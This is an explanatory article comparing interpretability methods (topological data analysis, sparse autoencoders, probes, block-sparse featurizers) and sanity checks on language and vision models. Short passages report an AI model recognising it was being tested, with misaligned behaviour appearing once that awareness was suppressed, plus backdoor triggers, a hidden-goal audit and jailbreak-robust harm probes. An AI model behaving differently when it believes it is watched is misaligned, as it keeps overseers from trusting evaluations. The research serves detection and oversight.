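A persistence diagram gives the number of loops but not the activations that form them. The Mapper method draws the cloud of activations as a graph whose nodes are groups of points. The user chooses a function that assigns a number to each point, such as the length of its vector, and divides the range of that number into overlapping intervals. A clustering method then groups the points whose values fall in each interval, and an edge joins any two groups that share a point.

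For the seven days, we could use the horizontal coordinate, with intervals from −1 to −0.1, −0.5 to 0.7, and 0.5 to 1. If the clustering method joins days up to 0.9 apart, Wednesday to Saturday form one group on the left, and Sunday to Tuesday form another on the right. The middle interval splits into two groups, Tuesday with Wednesday and Saturday with Sunday. The days they share link these four groups into a ring. If the method joined days up to 1.6 apart, the middle interval would form a single group, and the graph would be a chain instead of a ring.

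Ballester and colleagues describe TopoAct, a 2021 tool that applies Mapper to activations. In InceptionV1, one branching point separated animal legs from distorted faces, and a loop of six nodes contained different body parts of animals such as dogs and foxes. Researchers can use these graphs to form hypotheses, but a branch does not show that the network treats the two groups differently.

Others have used Mapper's results to change networks. Carlsson and Brüel Gabrielsson applied it to the weights of VGG-16, another image classifier, and found that a circle was the dominant shape in all but two of its 13 convolutional layers. Small patches of natural images have a similar structure. Constraining networks' weights to shapes like these improved their performance on new images. Another team used Mapper to find groups of misclassified activations and trained networks further on them. This slightly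 improved a small network for handwritten digits but had no effect on a larger one for photographs.

### Do layers simplify the data?

Much early work studied whether a classifier gradually untangles its data. A layer that only stretches and bends the space can't change any Betti numbers, but ReLU can, because it maps every negative value to zero. For example, clusters of points around −1 and −3 both end up at zero and become a single piece.

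In 2020 Naitzat and colleagues trained simple networks to separate two classes of artificial data with known Betti numbers. Ballester and colleagues report that these numbers fell from layer to layer. The number of pieces fell faster with ReLU-like activation functions than with smooth ones, and narrow layers simplified the data faster than wide ones.

In 2021 Wheeler and colleagues obtained different results. In 11-layer networks, topological complexity rose through the first layers and fell only in the last ones. In seven-layer networks whose layers became narrower, it fell at first and then, on average, rose towards the end. The results may differ partly because the teams measured complexity differently. On artificial data, Naitzat's team counted holes at one fixed scale, while Wheeler's combined the lifetimes of holes at all scales, so a few large holes could outweigh many small ones.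 Ballester and colleagues suggest that the experiments were too simple to settle the question. Both teams observed trained networks without testing whether simpler topology helped the networks classify.

### Following loops through a language model

Finding a loop in layer 10 and another in layer 11 doesn't show that they are the same loop. Zigzag persistence can follow a loop from one layer to the next. Ordinary persistent homology only ever adds edges, but between two layers some points move together and others move apart. *Topology-Aware Layer Pruning for Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the general definition, a sequence of shapes in which each step may add parts or remove them. To build one, researchers place the part that two layers share between them:

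$$K_1 \supseteq K_1 \cap K_2 \subseteq K_2 \supseteq K_2 \cap K_3 \subseteq K_3 \cdots$$

Here $K_\ell$ is the shape formed by the points in layer $\ell$. A loop survives into the next layer if the part shared by the two layers' shapes still contains a loop around the same hole. Birth and death therefore refer to the layers where a loop appears and disappears, instead of distances.

*Persistent Topological Features in Large Language Models* (Gardinazzi, Viswanathan et al., 2024) applied this to Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B, which all have 32 layers. Each point was the activation for the last token of one prompt. The researchers linked each point to its four nearest neighbours, because four gave the most holes, and repeated the analysis on 16 sets of 500 prompts.

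The method found tens of thousands of loops per layer, so no one interpreted them individually. Together, they measure how quickly the model rearranges the prompts relative to one another. Early layers created many short-lived loops, which means neighbours changed quickly. Loops born in the middle layers tended to last longest. Relatively few new short-lived loops then appeared until the last two or three layers, where the prompts moved apart and together again.

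The team compared these phases with the effect of removing five adjacent layers at a time. On Winogrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to, removing early layers reduced accuracy almost to chance. Removing layers after the middle had little effect on accuracy, except close to the end.

They then used topology to decide which layers to remove permanently. For comparison, they removed the same number of layers with two simpler methods, which look for layers that change the activations least. Both simpler methods chose the same layers. These are some of the accuracies, in per cent:

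| Model and test | Full model | Topological choice | Similarity choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, MMLU | 45.7 | 37.4 | 44.0 |
| Llama 3, MMLU | 65.1 | 53.4 | 53.4 |
| Mistral, MMLU | 62.4 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Pythia, Winogrande | 63.3 | 55.7 | 58.1 |

Across all 11 comparisons, the topological choice was better in five, equal in three and worse in three. A much simpler measure of change identified dispensable layers about as well. Pruning hurt performance substantially with either method. On HellaSwag, where guessing gives 25%, Mistral fell from 62.8% to 36.7% with the topological choice. The experiment intervenes on the model by removing layers, so it tests whether the model needs those layers but not whether it needs the loops.

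### Are two algorithms really one?

Betti numbers are more informative when theories predict different values for them. In 2023 Zhong and colleagues reported that small networks learn two different algorithms for modular addition, which means adding $a$ and $b$ and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue that the two algorithms are the same, using networks that add modulo 59.

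Both proposed algorithms place each number on a circle, at an angle $\theta_a = 2\pi f a/59$ for some whole number $f$. The Clock algorithm adds the angles, so its results lie on a circle. The Pizza algorithm adds the two points as vectors:

$$(\cos\theta_a + \cos\theta_b,\ \sin\theta_a + \sin\theta_b)$$

The length of this vector is $2\,|\cos((\theta_a-\theta_b)/2)|$. It is 2 when $a$ and $b$ are equal and almost 0 when they are on opposite sides of the circle, so the results fill a disc, which lacks the circle's single loop.

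Earlier work had found that a first-layer neuron, before its nonlinear function, computes approximately $\cos(\theta_a + \phi_L) + \cos(\theta_b + \phi_R)$, with fixed angles $\phi_L$ and $\phi_R$. If both angles equal $\phi$, this can be rewritten as

$$(\cos\theta_a + \cos\theta_b)\cos\phi - (\sin\theta_a + \sin\theta_b)\sin\phi$$

Every neuron with the same $f$ then depends on the same two numbers, the coordinates of the Pizza disc. If the two angles are unrelated, the neurons depend on four numbers, $\cos\theta_a$, $\sin\theta_a$, $\cos\theta_b$ and $\sin\theta_b$, which trace out a torus. The first-layer activations don't form the Clock's circle in either case.

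Across hundreds of trained networks, neurons in both the supposed Clock and the supposed Pizza networks responded most strongly when $a$ and $b$ were equal or close, as expected if the two angles match. In one published example of each, two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variance in a group of neurons. Persistent homology, applied to 100 training runs of each model, mostly showed discs in the first layer of both kinds of network. It showed a torus in networks that received $a$ and $b$ side by side instead of added together. Later layers had discs or circles.

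This is good evidence that the supposed Clock networks don't compute a Clock in their first layer, and the evidence is much stronger with the algebra than with the Betti numbers alone. Persistent homology sometimes indicated a disc in the logits, but in every such case that the researchers checked by hand, it had missed a small hole.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues go further and claim that all the networks use one algorithm. They include the torus networks because adding pairs of coordinates turns the torus into the disc. A torus and a disc have quite different Betti numbers, so this grouping rests on the equations rather than the topology. Two networks whose representations have the same shape could also use that shape differently in later layers. The main experiments don't test this because they observe trained networks without altering their activations.

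### Separating classes

Athreya and Rosen count only pieces, because they want to know at which layer a classifier separates its classes. Counting pieces is nearly the same as single-linkage clustering, an older method that repeatedly merges the two closest groups. Their tool adds linked charts that show which inputs each piece contains.

They tested it on an image classifier with 96% accuracy, using 20 photographs from each of ten classes. At layer 9 the classes quickly merged into one piece as the threshold rose, while at layer 11 they stayed separate for longer. The tool chooses the thresholds to highlight with a score:

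$$Q = 0.7 \times \text{purity} + 0.3 \times \text{homogeneity}$$

Purity is the share of images that belong to the majority class of their piece. Homogeneity is the share that fall in the piece containing most of their class. If each of the 200 images is its own piece, purity is 1 and homogeneity is 0.05, so $Q$ is 0.715. If they all form one piece, purity is 0.1 and homogeneity is 1, so $Q$ is 0.37. A network can therefore score fairly high without grouping any images. The score also depends on labels, and the analysis finds separation without testing whether the classifier relies on it.

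### Shapes that accompany errors

If a model's activations take on a distinctive shape when the model is likely to be wrong, developers could use that shape as a warning. Hu and Ghelichi (2026), in *Topological Signatures of Context-Level Reliability in TabPFN*, looked for such a shape in TabPFN, a transformer that predicts labels for the rows of a table from examples in its input. They generated data on six known surfaces and curves, including a torus and a knot, so that they would know the true probability of every label. They made the tasks harder by adding noise, irrelevant columns and distortion. They then used zigzag persistence to follow the model's activations through its 12 layers.

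In their largest experiment, 45 runs on a distorted circle, they counted the pieces that appeared across the layers. This count had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the average gap between the model's confidence and the true probability, compared with only 0.52 for the total lifetime of loops. A graph of 5,000 points linked to four neighbours each can have at most about 15,000 independent loops, and even fairly easy tasks came close to this limit. Whether loops look informative can therefore depend on how many points the researchers sample.

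The correlation of 0.92 may partly reflect task difficulty, which Hu and Ghelichi varied and which can affect both the activations and the errors. The share of predictions that differed from the best possible ones was 1.5% on the three easiest levels and 22.3% on the three hardest. A practical warning of bad predictions would have to distinguish them from good ones on tasks of similar difficulty.

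HalluZig applies the same idea to language models. It turns each layer's attention pattern into a graph and uses zigzag persistence to look for signs of unreliability in how the graph changes from layer to layer.

*Understanding Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models via Topological Data Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies a model's written reasoning instead of its activations. Li and colleagues convert each reasoning step into a vector and compute the persistent homology of the resulting points. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, accuracy was 67% when the model wrote a single chain of steps, 75.5% when it explored a tree and 79% when it explored a graph. The average number of loops also rose, from 0.08 to 0.27 to 0.70. However, exploring more possibilities may raise accuracy and the number of loops independently. Li and colleagues also add each step's position in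 the chain, tree or graph to its vector, so part of the shape they measure comes from their method.

A study of hidden triggers came closer to suggesting a mechanism. Ballester and colleagues recount how Zheng and colleagues trained 70 image classifiers normally and 70 on data containing a trigger that forces a particular answer. They treated neurons as points and placed those with correlated activations close together. Separate groups of neurons merged at shorter distances in the networks with a trigger. Some loops in those networks also included links between early and late layers that the normal networks lacked. Such links might carry the trigger almost directly to the output, but researchers would have to ablate the neurons involved to test this.

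Simpler measures may work as well as topological ones. Girrbach and colleagues used non-topological summaries to reproduce most of the information in one of the field's most influential studies. Ballester and colleagues cite this result and call for more such comparisons, since most topological studies lack a theory to explain why a topological summary should predict a network's behaviour.

### Training features to have a readable shape

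Gaukstad, Vaupel and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Coherent Representations*, use topology to change what a network learns. A sparse feature could respond only to Monday and Thursday. A coherent feature has to respond to inputs that lie close together, such as Monday and Tuesday. For a feature $c_j$, the researchers measure the spread of the inputs that activate it:

$$\text{Var}(c_j) = \sum_i v_i\,\lVert r_i - \psi_j\rVert^2$$

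Here $r_i$ is the activation vector for input $i$, $v_i$ is that input's share of the feature's activity, and $\psi_j$ is the average of these vectors weighted by those shares. On the circle of weekdays, a feature that responds equally to Monday and Thursday has a variance of 0.95, while one that responds equally to Monday and Tuesday has a variance of 0.19.

The definition also requires each input to activate only similar features. Another condition, covering, ensures that each input has a feature that describes it well and that each feature is necessary for some input. If all these quantities are at most $\varepsilon$, and averaging never increases distances, then the inputs and the features have similar persistence diagrams. The births and deaths of matching holes differ by at most $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, and only holes that last for $2\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ or less can lack a match. If the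 inputs lie on a large enough circle, the features must form one too.

In the team's illustration, $\varepsilon$ is 0.18, so holes that last for up to 0.85 have no guaranteed match. Distances are rescaled to average 1. On that scale, the loop of seven weekdays lasts for 0.74 and is not guaranteed a match, but the loop of a densely sampled circle lasts for 1.36 and is guaranteed one.

Gaukstad and colleagues turned these conditions into a training penalty. The penalty produced the expected shapes in networks trained to reconstruct rotated digits. In a token embedding for the language model BERT, it produced features for years, family relationships and place names, while only requiring activations to be non-negative produced almost no such features. Because the penalty is applied during training, it can make a new network easier to read but doesn't explain an existing one.

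### Editing the relations between concepts

Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, compute a persistence diagram for concepts instead of activations. They give each concept a score $m_i$ for how much better a probe predicts it than a constant guess does. They then erase one concept from the activations and measure how much the other's score falls. Averaging the two directions gives an interference $\rho_{ij}$ between 0 and 1, which they convert into a level:

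$$s_{ij} = \min(m_i, m_j)\,\rho_{ij}$$

The result is like a landscape in which each concept is a peak and each pair of concepts has a pass between them. If two concepts have scores of 0.8 and 0.6 and their interference is 0.5, the pass between them is at 0.3. As a threshold falls, the lower peak appears at 0.6 and merges with the higher one at 0.3, which gives the point (0.3, 0.6) in the diagram.

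Pont and Garth edit a network by specifying the diagram they want and training a transformation of the activations to produce it. They lower the pass to 0 to separate the two concepts, or lower a peak to 0 to remove that concept. They used this method to disentangle an unwanted concept from the main task before erasing it with existing methods. This raised accuracy on the group of examples where the classifier did worst by an average of 21.89 points, while leaving a similar amount of the unwanted concept behind.

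Most of the studies above measure a topological summary and look for a correlation, whereas this one sets the summary and observes what changes. But the concepts must come from labels or another discovery method, and the diagram omits many of the relations between them. Ten concepts form 45 pairs, but the diagram records only nine merges, so some interference can change without changing the diagram.

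## Probes, features, geometry and topology compared

Researchers can apply probes, sparse autoencoders, fitted curves and persistent homology to the same activations and compare what they learn from each. The ring of seven weekdays is a useful first case because we already know the right answer.

### Seven days, four methods

Place the days on a circle of radius 1 again, with Monday at (1, 0) and each day 51.4° after the last.

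Seven linear probes, one for each day, can identify the days perfectly. The probe for Monday takes the dot product of each day's vector with (1, 0), which is 1 for Monday, 0.62 for Tuesday and Sunday, and lower for the rest, so a threshold of 0.81 separates Monday from every other day. The other six probes work the same way. No single probe reveals the ring, because each one only separates its day from the others. Comparing the probes' directions would reveal it, since neighbouring days have a cosine of 0.62 and days three apart have a cosine of −0.90, but a researcher would have to think of comparing them.

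An SAE could learn one feature for each day, or it could share features between days. Covering the whole ring takes at least three features, leaving aside the SAE's constant offset, because feature strengths can't be negative and two directions would therefore reach only a wedge of the plane. With directions at 0°, 120° and 240°, Tuesday is 1.07 times the first direction plus 0.90 times the second. The feature at 0° is then active from Saturday to Wednesday, which nobody would recognise as a concept. An L1 penalty favours one feature per day, because the penalty on Tuesday is then about half as large, although this takes seven features instead of three.

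A fitted circle gives each activation an angle. An activation halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday has its own position on the circle, at 77.1°, whereas the separate probes for the two days would both respond to it. Steering can also follow the arc. But the researcher has to supply the days and their order.

Persistent homology needs no labels and gives one loop. It doesn't give the days or their order, and it can't locate an individual activation.

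Rearranging the days shows how the methods differ. If the days go round the ring in alphabetical order, the probes are just as accurate, an SAE can still have a feature for each day, and there is still one loop. Only the fitted curve changes, because it would zigzag across the ring to follow calendar order. If each day instead has its own perpendicular direction, the probes and SAE features still work perfectly, and a flexible curve can still pass smoothly through all seven points. Only homology would show that the ring had gone, because every pair of days would be the same distance apart, so all the edges would appear at once and triangles would immediately fill in any loops.

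| Method | Needs beforehand | Returns | Intervention | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Labelled examples of the concept | A score for each activation | Possible along its direction, often with little effect | Very cheap to run, but every concept needs labels |
| SAE | Many unlabelled activations | Features that someone must then label | Possible on each feature | Expensive to train, then covers up to millions of features |
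| Fitted curve | Labelled values and a proposed shape | A position and a path | Possible along the path | One concept at a time |
| Persistent homology | A set of activations and a choice of distance | Numbers of pieces, loops and cavities | None by itself | Triangles grow with the cube of the number of points |

### How SAEs divide up a curve

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied which solutions SAEs actually learn. They say that an SAE captures a shape if one small group $S$ of features can rebuild every point $x$ on it:

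$$\Big\lVert x - \sum_{i \in S} f_i(x)\, d_i \Big\rVert \le \varepsilon$$

Here $f_i$ is the strength of feature $i$, $d_i$ is its direction, and $\varepsilon$ is the error allowed. The group can have no more features than the shape's space has dimensions. For a ring the limit is two, one fewer than non-negative strengths require.

In compact capture, a small group of features can rebuild the whole shape. In shattering, different parts of the shape activate almost entirely different features, as when each day has its own feature. In dilution, neighbouring parts share some features, but no small group can rebuild the whole shape.

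The researchers first used artificial data built from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres, doughnut surfaces and Möbius strips, which they placed at random in a space of 128 dimensions. Each artificial activation was the sum of one point from each of four shapes. They then trained TopK SAEs with 512 features, allowing between 3 and 25 to be active at once. With few active features, the SAEs shattered the shapes. Compact capture was best at an intermediate number, and beyond that the shapes became diluted. The number of active features, which researchers usually choose for other reasons, can therefore determine which of the three results the same data produces.

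In Llama 3.1 8B, they found dilution. They trained five types of SAE on layer 19 and analysed those that explained more than 85% of the variance. Reconstructions of shapes such as the ring of weekdays and the curve of years kept improving well after the number of features exceeded the number of dimensions the shape needed. Most of the SAEs had some features for the last digit of a year, which were active once every ten years, and others for the decade. The curve is still present in the combined activity of these features, but not in any single feature.

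These results may also help explain why SAEs trained from different random seeds learn different features. Bhalla and colleagues compared different SAEs and found that the individual directions matched poorly, but the patterns of feature activity on the points of a single shape were strongly aligned. The SAEs therefore seem to have divided up the same curve in different ways.

### Grouping features to recover the curve

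A list of features can miss structure such as the curve that arranges words by how closely they rhyme with "-ore". The curve runs from words such as "door" through near-rhymes such as "car" to poor rhymes such as "wire". Goodfire lists 23 SAE features that together rebuild it. Their automated labels include words beginning with "Hor", words beginning with "Port", absorption, human evolution and triangles. None of the labels mentions rhyme, though many mention the letters "or", so a person who saw the whole list might suspect a pattern in spelling or sound. But in an SAE with tens of thousands of features, nobody would know to read those 23 together.

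Bhalla and colleagues group features by when they are active. They record each feature as $s_i = 1$ if it is active and $s_i = -1$ if it is not, then fit an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets:

$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\, s_i s_j + \sum_i h_i s_i\Big)$$

The number $h_i$ accounts for how often feature $i$ is active. The coupling $J_{ij}$ is positive if features $i$ and $j$ are active together more often than the rest of the model predicts, and negative if they are active together less often. Suppose the Monday and Tuesday features are each active on 1% of tokens. If they were unrelated, they would be active together on about 100 tokens in a million. If they are never active together, their coupling is negative, which suggests that they are alternatives within one concept. Features that jointly span a shape tend to have positive couplings, so a strong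 coupling of either sign is evidence that two features belong together.

The angle between two features is a much worse guide to whether they belong to the same concept. On the ring, Monday and Thursday point in nearly opposite directions, though both are days. The researchers tested this with nine features, three each for colours, days and temperature. The couplings separated the groups clearly, but the cosines between the features' directions did not. A much simpler measure, how often one feature is active when another is, also separated them clearly.

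The method, applied without labels to an SAE for Llama 3.1 8B, recovered shapes for temperature, colour and political bias. It also found one that nobody had specified, for the degree of measurement error in scientific text. In Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, the labels at the two ends of the temperature curve describe cold weather and extreme heat. Bhalla and colleagues still call the method a workaround, because features that belong to several shapes make the groups less distinct.

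### Features with several dimensions

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, changed the SAE itself. In their block-sparse featurizers, the basic unit is a block of $b$ directions instead of one direction:

$$\hat{x} = \sum_g z_g D_g$$

Here $D_g$ holds the directions of block $g$, and $z_g$ is a vector of $b$ numbers, which can be negative. In the simplest version, the featurizer keeps the $k$ blocks whose $z_g$ has the largest norm and sets the others to zero. The norm of $z_g$ indicates how strongly the concept is present, and the individual numbers indicate which value the concept has.

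A block with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) can represent the whole ring of weekdays. Tuesday is (0.62, 0.78), Friday is (−0.90, −0.43), and every day's vector has length 1. An SAE needs at least three features to represent the same ring, and neither of the SAE solutions above has a single unit for "day of the week".

In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun measured how much of each shape's variance a single unit recovered from artificial sums of known shapes. Three versions of the block-sparse featurizer scored between 0.93 and 0.97, against a ceiling of 0.99, and a TopK SAE scored about 0.53. The test favours blocks, because the data follow exactly the pattern that blocks assume and one SAE direction can't rebuild a curved shape. But blocks still scored higher when the SAE could use its best group of directions, with as many directions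 as a block contains.

Nobody knows the true shapes in a real model, so the researchers compared how many bits each method needs to describe an activation. The total includes the choice of active units, their strengths, the remaining error and a share of the dictionary itself. Blocks save the most bits on the choice of active units. Choosing 10 active four-dimensional blocks out of 1,000 takes about 78 bits, while choosing the same number of directions individually, 40 out of 4,000, takes about 319. On DINOv3, a vision model, blocks needed fewer bits than an SAE at every dictionary size and sparsity tested. Blocks of two to four dimensions worked best. Even when blocks could use 16 dimensions, they effectively used about three on average.

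The researchers also returned to the curve detectors in InceptionV1, neurons that each respond to curves at a particular angle. A single block was active at every angle and represented the full range as one continuous shape. About 59% of the block's variance followed a wave that repeats every 360°, and another 18% followed one that repeats every 180°. The second wave may explain why some curve neurons respond equally to a curve and the same curve turned upside down. In DINOv3, across twelve 3D models, one block tracked how much sunlight reached an object and another tracked its shadow. The researchers could check both against the settings of the software that drew the scenes.

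Blocks have had less testing on language. Fel and colleagues suspect blocks would be a poor match for language or video, where the structure may be hierarchical or change over time. A fixed block size also fits poorly if weekdays need two dimensions and Haiku's curve for counting characters needs six. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Jerpelea, 2026) therefore proposes blocks of different sizes.

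### AxBench

A method can describe activations well without being useful for a practical task. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared how well methods detect concepts and steer models. Its concepts came from the labels of public SAE features for Gemma 2 2B and 9B, with 500 concepts for each of four layers. For each concept, methods that need labelled examples could learn from 144 short texts, half of which contained the concept.

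For detection, the score is the AUROC. For steering, researchers push the concept into the model's answers to ordinary instructions. A language model then rates each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it includes the concept, follows the instruction and is fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a zero on any of them gives zero. These are the averages over the four layers:

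| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE feature chosen with the labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |

Most of the SAE's disadvantage in detection came from its labels. Using the 144 texts to choose a feature, instead of relying on the published labels, raised the score from 0.695 to 0.917. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the automated labels tend to describe single tokens and miss more abstract concepts. The test was also fairly easy, since counting words, which doesn't involve examining the model at all, scored almost as well as the best methods.

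Better labels did not help with steering. The linear probe was nearly the best detector in this table but the worst at steering. Marks and Tegmark found the same gap between classifying statements and changing what a model treats as true. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues designed, learns one direction for both tasks and steers much better. But prompting the model to include the concept worked better than any method that changed its activations.

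Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that this was unfair to SAEs. When they used labelled data to select and relabel features, SAEs came close to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that averaged 0.615 in the original steering test. So SAE dictionaries can contain directions that steer well, but they are hard to find. However, choosing features with labelled data gives up the SAE's main advantage over a probe.

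### SAE features against ordinary probes

A probe can also use SAE features as its input instead of raw activations. Researchers hoped this would help when labelled examples were scarce or unreliable, because the probe could choose among ready-made concepts. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) tested the idea on many datasets. SAE probes sometimes did better on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods brought no consistent improvement. They also seemed good at finding faulty data and misleading correlations, until the researchers matched those results with simpler methods. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes this as a repeated pattern, in which an SAE looked promising but lost its advantage once the researchers had built a strong enough alternative.

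Also in 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAE features would help probes work on unfamiliar inputs. They trained probes to detect harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B, then tested the probes on prompts from other datasets with new jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's refusals. They expected a probe limited to a few SAE features to do better because it would be less able to learn incidental patterns.

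Instead, an ordinary linear probe was almost perfect even on the unfamiliar prompts, and the best single SAE feature did worse. Probes that used five or more features came close to the ordinary probe but lost more accuracy when the prompts changed. Training the SAEs further on chat data narrowed the gap but did not close it.

Shattering could explain part of this result. A single direction might separate all harmful requests from harmless ones even if the SAE divides the harmful ones among features for weapons, fraud and hacking. A probe on SAE features would then need several of them to cover every harmful request, and might still miss kinds of harm that were rare in training. Smith and colleagues consider several such explanations and can't tell which is right. Whichever it is, a company that already has labelled examples would do better with the ordinary probe.

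The SAE was useful for checking the data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, which distinguished the two sets only because all the questions were in the harmless one. The team corrected this before comparing the methods, so the ordinary probe benefited too. They doubt that they would have noticed the problem with linear probes alone, although researchers in the other study found similar problems by reading the texts to which a linear probe responded most strongly.

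### DeepMind's change of strategy

After these results, DeepMind's interpretability team gave basic research on SAEs a lower priority. Later in 2025, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, it gave up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal and recommended proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks that stand in for a real safety problem. The team had spent much of 2024 on SAEs, mostly improving the balance between sparsity and reconstruction error, and felt that it had learned little about whether they were useful. It now recommends trying the simplest methods first, including just reading what a model writes.

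*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) cites Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an example. The model had shown no misaligned behaviour, but it often recognised that it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a simple steering vector for that awareness, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to roughly 8%. SAE features did no better than the simple vector.

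Some researchers object to choosing work this way. Commenters on the essay argue that nobody could have predicted the uses of most major scientific discoveries, so a field that demands quick results on practical tasks may miss the most important discoveries. The team accepts that part of the field should do open-ended research, but its members disagree about how much.

### Concepts nobody thought to label

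The contests above favor probes, because a researcher chooses the concept and supplies the labels. An SAE can suggest concepts the researcher had not thought to look for, such as question marks in a dataset about harm. DeepMind's essay still recommends SAEs for this purpose. Its examples include features that show whether a model can recall facts about a person or place, and others that helped auditors discover a hidden goal. On this view, it makes sense to use an SAE to find an unexpected concept, then collect examples and train a probe for it.

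Other methods can also find unexpected things. Sam Marks, who wrote *The Geometry of Truth* with Tegmark, accepts that searching the training data by meaning worked well in the hidden-goal exercise. SAEs may also miss many features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* found that three of four SAE types recovered only 7–9% of the true features in artificial data.

Marks thinks even a perfect SAE might not have produced better probes in DeepMind's experiment, because the experiment depends on a separate assumption that classifiers generalise better when they use only a few concepts. He thinks a fairer test would let a person read the features and remove the irrelevant ones. He and his colleagues did this with a classifier that predicted people's professions from short biographies and had come to rely on gender. They removed the gender features without using any examples labelled by gender.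 He concedes that deleting gendered words also worked well, which makes the task a less impressive demonstration.

Marks estimates that only about 35% of the expected value of interpretability comes from discovering unanticipated problems, and that more comes from cases where researchers know what the problem is but no dataset can isolate it. For example, a model might output either what it represents as true or what it predicts a person would believe. If people supply the labels, the two kinds of answer look the same in every example, so a probe can't learn to separate them. Reading the model's features might distinguish them. Another commenter doubted that such cases would be common if researchers put as much effort into collecting data as into interpretability.

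Another reply is that the model's category may not match the human one. If the model groups requests by something close but not identical to harmful intent, an SAE that found this category would match human labels less well than a probe trained on them, but it might better predict when the model will refuse. The DeepMind comparison measured agreement with human labels, so it couldn't detect this advantage.

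### Topology against simpler methods

There is much less evidence of this kind for topology. None of the topological studies described in the previous section compares a topological summary with a linear probe trained on the same activations and labels. The closest comparison is the experiment on removing layers from language models, where topology and a simple measure of change performed about equally well.

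The methods are hard to compare partly because a probe scores a single activation, while homology describes a whole set of activations. To compare them, researchers would need a task where each decision is based on a set, such as judging whether an answer is wrong from the activations of all its tokens.

Homology also doesn't separate concepts that are present at the same time. Suppose every prompt mentions both a day and a month, and the model represents them as two rings in perpendicular planes. Their sums form the surface of a doughnut. Homology detects its two loops and cavity, but not which loop belongs to the days. Bhalla and colleagues prove a related limit for dictionaries made of points instead of directions. If only one concept is present at a time, such points could lie close enough to its curve for homology to recover the shape. When concepts add up, each point represents a combination,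 such as a Monday in March, and lies away from both rings.

A fair comparison would test homology against other simple methods as well as a probe. Suppose one kind of input produces activations spread evenly around a ring of radius 1, and another produces activations spread evenly over a disc with the same centre and radius. Both average to the centre, so a linear probe on the average can't distinguish them, while homology finds a loop only in the ring. But the average squared length is 1 for the ring and 0.5 for the disc, so this simple calculation would distinguish them too.

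## Checking whether an explanation is true

A method can do best at a task in a fair comparison and still give a false account of the network, because it can convincingly describe something that isn't there.

### The dead salmon

In the best-known example, from neuroscience, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it what the people were feeling. Their study, *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, compared the signal during the photographs with the signal at rest in each of 8,064 small volumes, or voxels. At a threshold of p < 0.001, 16 voxels showed a significant difference, including a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity.

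With 8,064 tests and a threshold of one in a thousand, about eight voxels would pass by chance. Neighbouring voxels also share noise, so false results tend to form clusters that look like brain regions. When the researchers corrected for the number of tests, no voxels remained significant.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls an analysis a "dead salmon" when it explains a system by a mechanism that the system can't contain. A network with random weights is a convenient test case because it has learned nothing. The paper first repeats the original mistake of not correcting for the number of tests, using a copy of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, with random weights. Several patterns in its activations correlate "significantly" with whether a film review is positive. A standard correction should remove these correlations. Results that easily beat chance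 but also appear in a random network are harder to deal with.

### Explanations of random networks

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested methods that highlight the pixels behind an image classifier's answer. They replaced the classifier's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input. Maps from plain gradients and GradCAM changed, as they should. Maps from Guided Backprop hardly changed, even when every weight was random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained network. The outline of a bird seems a plausible reason for answering "bird", so looking at the maps would not have revealed the problem.

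A failure of this kind can also come from the test images. If an image contains only a bird, a good map and an edge detector may both outline the bird. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) instead used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. On these images, Guided Backprop highlighted the right object in trained networks and gave visibly different maps for random ones.

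For probes, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* compares a trained network with many random copies and calculates

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{random copies that score at least as well}}{1 + \text{random copies}}$$

With 20 random copies, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, so 20 copies can be enough for a significant result at the 0.05 level. The paper used 100. Probes for sentiment did much better than guessing at every layer of trained BERT, but they didn't do significantly better than probes on the random copies at any layer. Probes for parts of speech did so only at the middle layers.

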